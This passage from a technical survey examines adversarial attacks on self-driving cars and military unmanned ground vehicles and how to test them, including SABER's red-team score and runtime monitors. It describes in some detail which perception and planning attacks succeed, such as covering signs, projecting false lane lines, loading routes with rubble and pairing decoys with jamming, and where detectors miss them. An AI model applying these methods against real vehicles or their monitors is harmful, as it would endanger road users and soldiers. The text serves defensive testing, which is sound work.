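Another reason not to rely on the zeros is that the simulation dropped detections at random, frame by frame, which makes long gaps rare. If real misses come in clusters, the tracker loses the sign more often than it did in the simulation. The same study found that an older attack for hiding pedestrians caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, even before any redesign.

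If a car doesn't store a sign as soon as it detects it, a false sign also has to stay recognisable long enough to affect the car. In a simulator, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older kinds of false sign never did. The car could recognise the new sign from about 30 metres away, compared with about 15 for one of the older ones, so it had more time to respond.

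Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, found the same in the CARLA simulator with patterned shirts that a driving model could mistake for stop signs. Only one of the 27 driving models they tried obeyed real stop signs properly, so they used that one. One pedestrian in a patterned shirt made the model report more stop signs but never made it stop. Two pedestrians standing still didn't stop it either, but two who kept pace with the car, so that the pattern stayed in view, stopped it in five of ten runs.

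In the control runs, shirts with the ordinary picture from which the researchers had made the pattern stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and plain shirts stopped it in one. If the adversarial changes made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in their favour at least as large as five stops to three about a third of the time. The test shows that moving pedestrians wearing a suitable picture can stop this car, but ten runs are too few to show how much the adversarial changes add.

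### Experiments on small cars

Small self-driving cars let researchers run closed-loop tests with real cameras and motors at little risk. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, drove one around an indoor track with stop signs. Once the car had detected a sign, they placed a pattern over it for half a second to three seconds. They counted late braking as a failure even if the car eventually stopped. The car made 30 valid stops out of 30 without the attack and 5 out of 30 with it. When software checked the camera's distance estimate against the lidar's and corrected the camera's estimate, the car made 24 valid stops under attack.

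Longer attacks succeeded more often here too. A half-second attack worked 50% of the time, a one-second attack 90%, and a three-second attack every time. Patterns that covered 30% or 60% of the sign never worked, because the detector still found the sign occasionally, which was enough to trigger the brakes. The successful patterns covered at least 90% of the sign. A plain card of that size would also hide a sign, so a test like this needs runs with a plain card to show what the pattern contributes. The number of runs is unclear, because ten runs with two stops each make 20 stops per setting, but the results list 30.

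Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, compared a wider range of attacks on a small car that followed a track by camera. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack, with ten trials per attack. The researchers also ran trials with no attack and sham trials, in which they went through the procedure without changing anything. They used two kinds of car, but the figures come from only one. These are some of the results, in the car's own steering units:

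| Attack | Where it acted | Average steering deviation | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.02 | – |
| False lane lines from a projector | On the track | 0.27 | None |
| One-step change to the image | In the software | 0.27 | 21% |
| Ten-step change to the image | In the software | 0.42 | 69% |
| False steering target | In the software | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Dropped frames | In the software | 0.08 | 75% |

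The ten-step attack altered the pictures the car steered by and also made it react late, because the car's own computer had to calculate the changes, which increased its processing time by 3,360%. A real attacker might do the calculation elsewhere. Dropped frames slowed the car's software at least as much but barely changed the steering, so most of the 0.42 probably came from the altered pictures. A tester could check this by running the calculation and discarding the result.

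The low steering deviation for dropped frames doesn't show that the attack is harmless, because a car steering smoothly by an old image can leave the track with almost no deviation in its steering command. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how far the car strayed from its path or whether it hit anything. Most of their attacks also assumed that someone had already broken into the software. Only the projector attack worked from outside, and they tested it on a car travelling at one to two metres per second with one camera and no other sensors to check it against.

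### From recorded data to a supervised road

Testing a full-size vehicle usually moves from cheap tests with many runs to expensive ones with few:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How often an input changes a module's output, over thousands of frames | What the vehicle would sense after its own mistake |
| Hardware on a bench | How the vehicle's own computer and software respond, including delays and sign memory | How real light reaches the camera, or how tyres and brakes behave |
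| Closed track | Whether the vehicle brakes, turns or stops wrongly, and by how much | Rare failures, or the effect of ordinary traffic |
| Supervised road | Whether the vehicle still drives normally in traffic with its defences switched on | The effect of attacks too dangerous to stage near the public |

On a bench, testers feed recorded data into the computer that the vehicle uses, or connect that computer to a simulator for a closed-loop test. A bench test can reveal overloads that would not occur on a faster office computer, such as the slowdown on the small car. Testers can also repeat one scene hundreds of times overnight, which helps them measure a failure that occurs in one run out of 50.

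Track tests add weather, vibration, motion blur and real braking. Testers should start at a low speed, such as 5 mph, for safety, then work up to the speed at which the vehicle would meet the attack, such as 30 mph. Soft targets or a stop line with a long empty stretch beyond it make higher speeds safer. Armies have ranges for testing their own vehicles, but they face the same trade-off between realism and the number of runs.

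On a public road, a false stop sign could endanger the driver behind the test vehicle, who never agreed to take part. Wang and colleagues kept their altered signs out of view of public roads even during the rooftop tests. Supervised road driving is more useful for finding out whether a defence makes normal driving worse. Software that ignores suspicious signs might pass every track test and then ignore a faded but genuine sign. If the safety driver takes over, testers should count the run as a failure until a replay shows that the vehicle would have coped on its own.

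Testers should take some attacks with low component-level scores to the track, as well as the highest-scoring ones. In the production-car tests, selecting only the highest-scoring attacks would have kept FTE, which failed everywhere, and might have dropped RP₂, which succeeded against car 2.

### What a test report must state

A reader can't judge a success rate without knowing how the testers produced it. A report should give at least the following:

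- The number of runs for each condition, including control runs with an unaltered sign and with a plain object of the same size. Repeated frames from one approach are not separate runs.
- The speed of each run, since speed changes both the braking distance and the number of chances to detect a sign.
- The distance at which the attack began and stopped working, and where the vehicle had to start braking.
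- Every failed attempt, including designs that the testers gave up on. Car 2's stop-sign function failed in 100% of runs with two designs and in 33% with all six. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions.
- The exact vehicle and software version. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to car 2's maker and agreed not to identify the car publicly. That protects owners, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether an update has fixed the problem.
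- The effect on motion, such as the speed at the stop line, the smallest gap to another road user or the time spent standing still. *AD²*, for example, scores traffic violations and how much of the route the car completes.

The last item requires more detail than whether the car braked. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second can brake at up to 6 m/s² but detects a stop sign only 12 metres before the line. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it crosses the line into the junction at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 12) = 9 metres per second, or 20 mph.

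An invented entry might read: "Software 8.3, dry road, daylight, 15 metres per second. Altered stop sign: 40 approaches, three crossings of the line, at 2, 4 and 9 metres per second. Unaltered sign: 40 approaches, no crossings. Eleven other designs: ten approaches each, no crossings." From this, a reader can calculate a failure rate of 7.5% with the altered sign, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 2% to 20%. The entry also shows that the testers picked the most successful of 12 designs. Even without this selection, luck would produce three crossings against none about 12% of the time. The sensible next step would be another 40 approaches with that design.

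## Armoured and unmanned military vehicles

The most detailed public tests of complete vehicles involve cars on paved surfaces. Military vehicles use similar sensors and learned software, but they often drive off-road, where an enemy may have had weeks to prepare the ground. Armies publish few test results, so testers often have to rely on inferences from car tests and simple physics, which they should keep separate from documented facts.

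### Who can correct the software

The crew of an armoured vehicle with automated driving hands part of the work to software, such as following the vehicle ahead in a convoy. Other armoured vehicles can run with or without a crew, such as the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle, which the US Army planned as a replacement for the Bradley, a tracked infantry carrier. An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) never has anyone aboard. Fox News' *Soldier-controlled autonomous robots call for fire in test, attack targets* describes an early Army experiment in which soldiers in two converted Bradleys controlled four robotic M113s, an older kind of tracked carrier.

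| Vehicle | Who can correct the software | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed, with automated driving | The crew | A narrow view from under armour, or too little time |
| With or without a crew | The crew if aboard, otherwise a remote operator | A narrow view on one mission, a lost radio link on the next |
| UGV | A remote operator | Jamming, or a hill that blocks the radio |

Test results for a vehicle with a crew don't apply to the same vehicle without one. Suppose the software makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 km and the crew corrects 18 of them, so that only two are recorded as failures. If the vehicle drives the same distance empty and out of radio contact, all 20 errors will be failures. Testers should count each correction by the crew as a failure, as with a safety driver, and they should test the vehicle both with and without a crew.

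A crew under armour may also miss many errors, though this is an inference and not a published measurement. With the hatches closed, soldiers look out through periscopes and camera screens. If a screen shows the software's camera image, a pulsed light or a film over the lens will mislead both the soldiers and the software. A periscope gives an independent view, but only of a narrow strip. A soldier might need two seconds to notice an error and take over, during which a vehicle moving at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph) covers 16 metres. Testers can measure how many errors the crew corrects in time by introducing errors while the hatches are closed.

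### What the US Army is testing now

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs RACER, a programme to make UGVs drive themselves over rough ground. On 15 October 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky. According to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026), US European Command had asked for the test to find out whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces without exposing soldiers.

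OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* relays the Army's own account, published on 22 October. An operator received a simulated warning based on satellite images and gave the vehicles their mission. The operator only has to mark a grid over a passable corridor to set a route, and the vehicles read the terrain with their own sensors. The lead vehicle drove up a track alone, detected a possible target halfway up a hill, and stopped to wait for orders. Two others moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away.

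The vehicles moved, detected targets and tracked them by themselves, but a person had to approve any shot. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA's Jason Gregory: "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger."

The Army called this the first complete test of the system, from satellite image to the ground. But it released no figures for hits, misses or response times, and its account, as reported by OKDiario, includes no attempt to deceive the vehicles. The demonstration shows that the vehicles can do the job at least once when nobody interferes. At 95% confidence, a single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. DARPA plans another test in December to collect soldiers' opinions.

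The Army also wants robots to clear paths through obstacles and minefields. *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026) reports that an engineer brigade used a heavy RACER vehicle in a breaching demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 2025. An officer quoted in the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* says the goal is for robots to lead the first wave and take on the most dangerous tasks.

The deadlines for wider use leave little time for repeated rounds of attack, repair and retest. In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach complex obstacles under enemy observation and fire, and it plans an assessment in early 2027 (Military Times, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, 2026). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists combat vehicles and breaching systems among those the Army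 must speed into service by fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also wants the new command to start work by 1 October 2027.

Some evidence suggests that soldiers can manage mixed groups of vehicles. In a two-week Army simulation described by Military Times, 13 soldiers operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and several aircraft against a human-controlled opposing force. They adapted quickly and reported a stable workload as the missions became more complex. These results don't show whether the workload would stay stable if an attack made both robotic vehicles fail at once.

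### How an enemy can use the ground

Unlike a prankster on a street, an army can dig, flood, block and mine the ground before the vehicle arrives. The Army's breaching programme documents that its robots will face obstacles the enemy has built. It is reasonable to infer that an enemy will design some obstacles specifically to mislead driving software, since armies already use decoys and camouflage against people.

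An enemy can redirect an unmanned vehicle by altering the terrain, without fooling its sensors. Off-road planners commonly give each stretch of ground a penalty, such as a high one for dense brush, and choose the route with the lowest total. Suppose a sheltered track has a penalty of 900 and an open road has one of 1,100. If an enemy adds rubble and branches worth 250 to the track, its total rises to 1,150. The vehicle will then take the open road, as the enemy intended, even though it has detected every object and calculated every penalty correctly. A human driver might wonder why fresh rubble had appeared on the only sheltered route, but a planner would need some representation of the enemy to treat the rubble as suspicious. In simulations using Sender and colleagues' generator, a few badly placed bushes caused a milder version of this problem by sending a vehicle in loops.

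In the Fort Knox test, the lead vehicle stopped when it detected a possible target and waited for orders. If that is its standard behaviour, an enemy could use a decoy to stop it at a chosen place. The operator might recognise the decoy and order the vehicle on, but jamming could block that order. Neither the decoy nor the jamming alone would hold the vehicle for long, so testing them separately could miss the problem. Testers should combine them and record how long the vehicle waits if no order arrives.

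Stopping is much more dangerous for a military vehicle than for a robotaxi. This too is an inference, based on the fact that these vehicles are sent close to the enemy. Suppose the enemy needs three minutes to aim at a stationary vehicle. A 30-second pause would do no harm, but a five-minute wait for a remote operator could get the vehicle destroyed. If the pass mark depended only on the average number of stops, ten harmless pauses would count as worse than one that led to the loss of the vehicle.

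### Missing data and battle damage

Off-road conditions are harder to cover in training data than road conditions. An older article by the U.S. Army reports that its researchers relied heavily on simulation before they began recording field data. The recordings added fallen branches, loose vegetation, dense shrubs and bodies of water, which are hard to simulate well. Some off-road conditions also change within a day. For example, a firm track can turn to mud after ten tanks have crossed it, while a map or the previous day's recording still shows it as firm.

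Data on battle damage are probably even scarcer, though this is also an inference, because nobody can collect many recordings of vehicles under fire. Enemy fire may crack a lens, bend a lidar mount or loosen a track so that the vehicle pulls to one side. The driving policy will then receive unfamiliar inputs, and the vehicle will respond to its steering commands in unfamiliar ways.

In the earlier count, an adversary on the road had 625 combinations of conditions to choose from. An army can also change the surface and damage the vehicle. With five values for each of these, there are 625 × 25 = 15,625 combinations to test. A simulator could run them all, but testers would have to pick a small share to run with real vehicles on a proving ground.

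Some damage is easy to simulate without harming the vehicle. On a vehicle with six main sensors, testers can switch off each sensor and each pair of sensors during ordinary drives, which makes 21 combinations (six single sensors and 15 pairs). They should do this partway through a drive, because a vehicle that starts with a missing sensor may not move, while one that loses a sensor at speed has to respond while moving.

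### Jamming, weight and shared software

Electronic warfare, which includes jamming radio and satellite signals, can cut a vehicle off from its operator. A former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks cites the disruption of remotely piloted systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine as a reason militaries need weapons with more autonomy.

DARPA designed the RACER software to drive without satellite positioning or prepared maps, according to Daigle (2026), *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*. Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS* reports that the vehicles build their own maps of the terrain as they advance. This removes one easy target for the enemy, but a vehicle that works out its position from its own movement accumulates errors. If the error grows by 1% of the distance driven, it reaches 20 metres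 after 2 km. In a corridor 40 metres wide, that could put a vehicle at the edge while its software still places it in the middle. Matching lidar scans to landmarks can correct the drift, but Nagata and colleagues found that this method is easiest to attack in open areas.

An operator with a working video link could compare the picture with a map and notice that the vehicle's estimated position has drifted. An enemy who jams both satellite and radio signals removes this check when it is most needed. Many test plans involve switching off one input at a time, but losing both at once is more realistic for military vehicles.

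Stopping distance and kinetic energy help estimate the danger to people nearby. On firm, dry ground, a vehicle moving at 8 metres per second that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in v²/(2a), or 5.3 metres. On loose ground, where it might manage only 2 m/s², it needs 16 metres. Weight doesn't appear in the formula, but a 9-tonne vehicle has six times the kinetic energy of a 1.5-tonne car at the same speed, so it may go straight through a wall that would have stopped the car. Soldiers on foot may also stay close to an armoured vehicle for cover. A sudden swerve that looks harmless on an empty range could kill one of them, so testers should place dummies where soldiers would walk and count a hit on a dummy as a collision.

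Shared software creates a further risk. According to Daigle, RACER aimed to produce algorithms, data and trained networks that can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. This suggests that a weakness in the software could appear in many different vehicles.

If each of four vehicles has a 5% chance of failing on a mission and the failures are independent, the chance that at least three fail is about 1 in 2,000. If they all fail on the same input, and an enemy has placed that input on their shared route, the chance is 1 in 20. Sending four vehicles instead of one then protects the mission much less than it seems to. Using different sensors or mounting heights might protect some of the vehicles, and testers can check this by running the same attack on each type. An update that repairs the rest of the fleet can't reach a vehicle while the enemy is jamming its radio link.

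### What a person approves

The human decision at Fort Knox limited the use of the weapon but not the driving. The operator received a cropped picture of each detection, which makes human approval a better defence against false targets than against patterns that hide real ones. Suppose an area contains ten real targets and ten decoys, and the software detects six of the targets and eight of the decoys. The operator receives 14 pictures and can reject the eight decoys, but can't correct the four missed targets because there are no pictures of them. A cropped picture may also leave out surroundings that would help expose a decoy, so testers should compare operators' decisions with cropped and full pictures.

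The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets US policy on such weapons and says that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive was first issued in 2012, and the latest version as of March 2026 dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A summary by the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, adds that a weapon must have shown suitable performance and reliability under realistic conditions. Those conditions should surely include deception for a vehicle that will meet an enemy.

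The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, although the former official recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it did. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. The wording alone doesn't require a person to approve each shot, as the operator did at Fort Knox.

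The directive's text may also have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. A tester should confirm which version is in force before using the 2023 requirements as a pass mark.

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, and the Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets. An unarmed supply vehicle that drives over a soldier is therefore outside its scope, even if an enemy caused the accident. Other safety rules may apply, but compliance with the directive is not evidence that a vehicle drives safely.

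A limit set by policy can also disappear without any change to the software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 foresees systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine looks ahead. A vehicle that is safe only because a person checks its targets needs a new test if that person's role changes. Testers should therefore record the software's own errors as well as the errors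 that remain after human review.

The Senate panel's proposed rules would require a way for operators to intervene or end an action, a fail-safe way to take manual control, and records of how the system selected targets. An enemy could jam the first two if they depend on a radio signal. The records would be valuable after a suspected attack if someone could recover them from the vehicle.

### Trials with few public numbers

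In 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested robotic vehicles under electronic attack in a trial called TORVICE, part of their AUKUS defence partnership. The trial shows that the three governments considered the threat serious enough to test jointly. Its use of real vehicles in contested conditions is close to what a tester would want, but very little of the outcome is public. Without the number of runs, the success rate of each attack and how the same vehicles perform when not under attack, outsiders can't tell whether the vehicles coped well or claim that any particular one is robust.

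TNO, a Dutch research organisation, studied patterns meant to hide military vehicles from a detector and found that range and scale make them less effective. Distance removes the detail, as it does with patterns on road signs. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records a pattern 2 metres wide as 40 pixels across from 50 metres away, but only four from 500. An enemy could use a larger pattern, but the vehicle's surface limits its size. A pattern designed for 500 metres also may not work at 50.

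This weakness should reassure an army that uses cameras to search for distant targets more than one that uses them to avoid collisions. A UGV moving at 8 metres per second on loose ground has to detect an obstacle by the time it is about 20 metres away. At that distance the same pattern covers 100 pixels, so its detail shows in the image. A test report should therefore give the detection rate at each range and state which decision depends on it. Lidar would give some protection, since a printed pattern doesn't change an object's shape.

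A Norwegian-led group has studied how a THeMIS, a tracked unmanned ground vehicle from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, should respond once someone has compromised part of its software. This threat differs from an unfamiliar scene. If an intruder changes the command "turn left" to "turn right", the cameras and the trained network may be working perfectly, and the vehicle has to detect that one of its other modules has been compromised. There would be no compromised module to find if an enemy instead redirected the vehicle by arranging rubble.

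A defence against software intrusion may therefore not protect a vehicle from unfamiliar scenes, or vice versa. A system that isolates a compromised module wouldn't detect the rubble, and a check for unusual images wouldn't detect an altered command. An intruder can also use compromised software to feed false images to an uncompromised network, as in the digital attacks on path planners, so an army needs to test both defences and how they interact.

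### SABER and its score

DARPA began the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme to build a red team for military AI. In the programme's introductory slides, Bastian (2025) wrote that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings. According to the slides, the Pentagon also lacked suitable tools, tested methods, a proving ground, and guidelines for certifying such a red team.

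In SABER's first exercise, one side tries to get a self-driving UGV across increasingly difficult terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to stop it. The red team can combine physical changes, adversarial AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. It aims to corrupt the vehicle's perception, including its position estimate, object labels and 3D map, and so affect its route choice, speed and safety. Bastian notes that ground vehicles follow predictable paths, while a drone can approach from any direction. This supports the concern about prepared ground, because an enemy who can predict a vehicle's path knows which ground to prepare.

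The SABER exercise covers ordinary cyber and electronic attacks only if they make the AI go wrong. Jamming that simply cuts the radio link would be outside its scope, so a good result wouldn't show that a vehicle can cope with losing contact with its operator.

The plan called for nine months of work with four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. Each produces a score for the red team:

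R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the vehicle's average speed under attack divided by its average speed without one. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, both scaled from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1. R rises as P, T or C falls, so an attack scores higher if it slows the vehicle more or is quicker or cheaper to create.

With invented numbers, suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, so that P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.3, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the sum is 0.3 + 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.5, and R is 2. Other attacks with the same weights show how the score behaves:

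| Invented attack | P | T | C | R | 1/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the vehicle by 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Same time and cost, no effect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| Same time and cost, stops the vehicle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| Almost free and instant, no effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Slowest and dearest, stops the vehicle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

The last two attacks get the same score, although one has no effect and the other stops the vehicle. A larger weight on P would separate them. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the attack that has no effect scores 1.25 and the one that stops the vehicle scores 5. Anyone who publishes R should also publish the weights and the three components.

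Bastian's slides set targets for R of 10%, 20% and 40% above the first experiment's value in the second, third and fourth experiments. A red team could reach these targets without slowing the vehicle any further. From R = 2, for example, the team could achieve a 20% rise to 2.4 by slowing the vehicle to 8.7 km/h instead of 12, or by leaving its speed at 12 km/h and cutting T from 0.5 to 0.17. Faster preparation matters to a commander judging how soon an enemy could attack, but it doesn't mean the vehicle has become easier to slow down.

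The ratio P should also compare speeds on the same terrain. If a vehicle drives at 12 km/h in a forest under attack and would drive at 14 km/h there without one, P is 12/14, or 0.86. Using its speed on grass without an attack, 20 km/h, would give 0.6, even though the trees caused most of that slowdown. Since the terrain gets harder during the exercise, testers need a run without an attack in each place.

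### What speed leaves out

Average speed can miss the worst results of an attack, which may leave the speed unchanged or even raise it. It is still a useful measure because it is easy to record, applies to any route and reflects the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and many perception errors do slow a vehicle down.

Suppose an attack makes the vehicle leave a sheltered track, where it drove at 20 km/h, for an open road, where it drives at 25 km/h. P is then 25/20, or 1.25, so by this score the attack helped the vehicle, even if the road exposes it to enemy fire. If an attack instead diverts the vehicle from a 6 km route to a 12 km one, both driven at 20 km/h, the journey doubles from 18 to 36 minutes, but P is still 1.

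Average speed also doesn't show when and where the vehicle slowed. A 10 km journey at 20 km/h takes 30 minutes. If the vehicle stops for five minutes, its average drops to 17.1 km/h and P is 0.86. Driving slightly slower throughout would give the same P, but this might hardly matter, whereas the stop could leave the vehicle in full view of the enemy for five minutes. A crash late in the journey can also distort the average if the calculation covers only the time before the crash.

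Testers should therefore check the supply vehicle's speed, its time in exposed places and its other pass and fail criteria on the same runs, so they can find attacks that look weak on one measure but serious on another.

Bastian's slides also call 1/R "a proxy measure for operational security risk", but 1/R falls as risk rises. In the table of invented attacks, it is 0.70 for the attack with no effect and 0.20 for one that has the same time and cost but stops the vehicle. A commander who read 1/R as risk would conclude that the second attack was less dangerous. The figure is closer to a measure of resistance, since it is high when attacks are weak, slow and expensive.

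Subtracting it from 1 would reverse the direction, giving 0.30 for the useless attack and 0.80 for the one that stops the vehicle. But the result still wouldn't be a risk in the usual sense, which combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. R leaves out the chance that an enemy will try the attack, the value of the cargo, the danger to nearby soldiers and the number of vehicles that share the fault. It also depends on the red team, so a low R alone doesn't show whether the vehicle is robust or the team was inexperienced.

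R is more useful for comparing the effectiveness of red teams, as its name in the slides suggests. If two teams attack the same vehicle on the same ground, with the same weights, the difference in R gives some indication of how their methods compare. The separate results would be more informative for deciding whether to send the vehicle out. These are how far each attack slowed or diverted the vehicle, how long the attack took to prepare, what it cost, and which of the enemies the vehicle may face could afford it.

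## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing a fallback

Tests before deployment can't cover every scene an adversary might stage, so a vehicle also needs protection while it drives. A runtime monitor is software that checks during the drive whether the vehicle's inputs or outputs are still reliable. A fallback is what the vehicle does when its normal driving is no longer reliable, such as slowing, stopping or handing over control. Engineers need to design the monitor and fallback together, because even an accurate alarm does harm if it triggers the response the adversary wanted.

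### Four signs that an input is unfamiliar

The most common approach is to measure how far an input lies from the training data in the driving model's internal features. Searching for the nearest training scene works for choosing test scenes, but it may be too slow in a moving vehicle. A cheaper method compares each feature with its average over the training data:

D(x) = √( Σⱼ ((Fⱼ(x) − μⱼ) / σⱼ)² )

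Here Fⱼ(x) is feature j of input x, μⱼ is that feature's training average and σⱼ is its spread. D is the Mahalanobis distance for features that vary independently. Suppose a model has two features, with averages of 10 and 50 and spreads of 2 and 10. An input with features 10 and 70 has D = 2, and one with features 18 and 50 has D = 4. If the alarm threshold is 3, only the second input triggers it, although the first is further from the averages in raw numbers.

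Disagreement among several models is another sign that an input is unfamiliar. Five separately trained networks might estimate that a lorry is between 29 and 31 metres away in a familiar scene, but between 15 and 50 in an unfamiliar one, because their training didn't lead them to a common answer. But networks trained on the same recordings can fail on the same inputs, and an attack that transfers between them may shift all five estimates in the same direction. Hodge and colleagues consider common versions of this method good enough for checking a model before release, but not for most safety-critical use on the road.

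A monitor can also use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network usually rebuilds images badly if they are unlike those it was trained on, so the monitor raises an alarm when the copy differs greatly from the original. Hodge and colleagues note that the method is less accurate near the edge of the training data.

The remaining sign is sensor measurements that conflict with each other or with physics. If two measurements taken a tenth of a second apart show a car on a town street moving five metres, its speed would be 50 metres per second, so at least one of the measurements is probably wrong.

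The table shows what each method is likely to catch and miss, judging by how it works:

| Method | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in internal features | Heavy blur, nearly black frames, strange objects the model can represent | Inputs designed to produce ordinary features |
| Disagreement among models | Attacks designed on one model that don't transfer | Attacks that transfer, gaps in shared training data |
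| Reconstruction error | Conspicuous patterns, damaged images | Pixel changes too small to affect the copy much |
| Conflict between sensors or with physics | False objects that only one sensor detects, sudden jumps | Coordinated false readings, slow shifts, real printed signs |

All four can miss a staged scene made of ordinary parts. For example, the simulated lead car that lured its follower into accelerating and then braked could do so at speeds the follower had seen in training. An unfamiliar input also isn't necessarily unsafe, as Hodge and colleagues stress, and a vehicle may cope well with something it has never encountered.

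### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Combining monitors helps, but their false alarms add up. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, using a network that finds the runway in images taken as an aircraft lands. They ran three monitors in sequence. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. Another compared the image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges with those of the training images. The last checked whether the network's internal features fell within the ranges seen in correct detections.

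| Monitors in use | Images with an undetected error | Images rejected although the network was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal features | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, so together they roughly halved the number that got through. But they rejected 41% of all images, and the network had been correct on three-quarters of those. A car that rejected images this often would spend much of its time in fallback. Dario and colleagues conclude that the rejection rate is too high for a safety-critical system.

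They then degraded the images. With mild random noise, the network was wrong on 32% of images, and the image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of all images. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 39%, and the same monitor caught only about one error in six. A monitor's performance on one kind of damage therefore does not reliably predict its performance on another.

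Dario and colleagues classify adversarial attacks as errors on inputs that resemble the training data. This is reasonable for tiny pixel changes, but not for a sign covered in strange patterns. Under this classification, the main defence is the internal-feature monitor, which caught only one in eight of the errors caused by mild noise. The researchers didn't test the monitor against an attack.

### A detector trained on three attacks

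*AD²* takes a different approach and trains a detector to recognise particular attacks. The researchers first measured how much damage those attacks do. In the CARLA simulator, two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove a busy 1,130-metre route while one of three attacks altered their camera images:

- Sound shakes the camera's image stabiliser and blurs the picture, which the researchers simulated by blurring the images.
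- Small pixel changes create "ghost" objects.
- Electromagnetic interference puts coloured strips across the picture.

The attacks were black-box and left the other sensors working. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for example, so a car that finishes the route after two such collisions scores 36.

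| Attack | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every fourth frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every eleventh frame | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, six settings | 1.1 to 60 | 35 to 70 |
| Interference, nine settings | 0.26 to 100 | 12.6 to 100 |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. In its worst result under interference, it committed no violations but got stuck after about three metres, which would be a complete success for an adversary who only wanted to immobilise it.

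The blur results are the most convincing because the damage increases steadily with the number of blurred frames. The results for the other two attacks are harder to interpret. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the interference settings, higher than its score with no attack, and a stronger attack sometimes did less harm than a weaker one. Each score seems to come from a single drive, so chance probably explains some of these differences.

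The detector examines the current and previous frames from three overlapping cameras. A small network condenses each image into 64 numbers, then checks whether the three views are consistent and whether the change between frames is plausible. It labels the input as normal or as one of the three attacks. After training on 11,210 samples from one route, it correctly labelled all 4,450 samples from another. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. A car at 30 metres per second travels about half a centimetre in that time.

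A method that looked only for unfamiliar images did much worse. It identified every blurred image, but labelled all the ghost-object images and 99% of the normal ones as interference. This supports training a detector on known attacks, but the trained detector's perfect score shows only that it recognises attacks it was trained on. A patterned sign that looks the same from every camera and in every frame might not disturb the consistency the detector relies on.

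The researchers also tested the detector separately from the driving. They suggest switching to a backup controller after an alarm but leave that to future work, so the study doesn't show how many of the 11 collisions a warning would have prevented.

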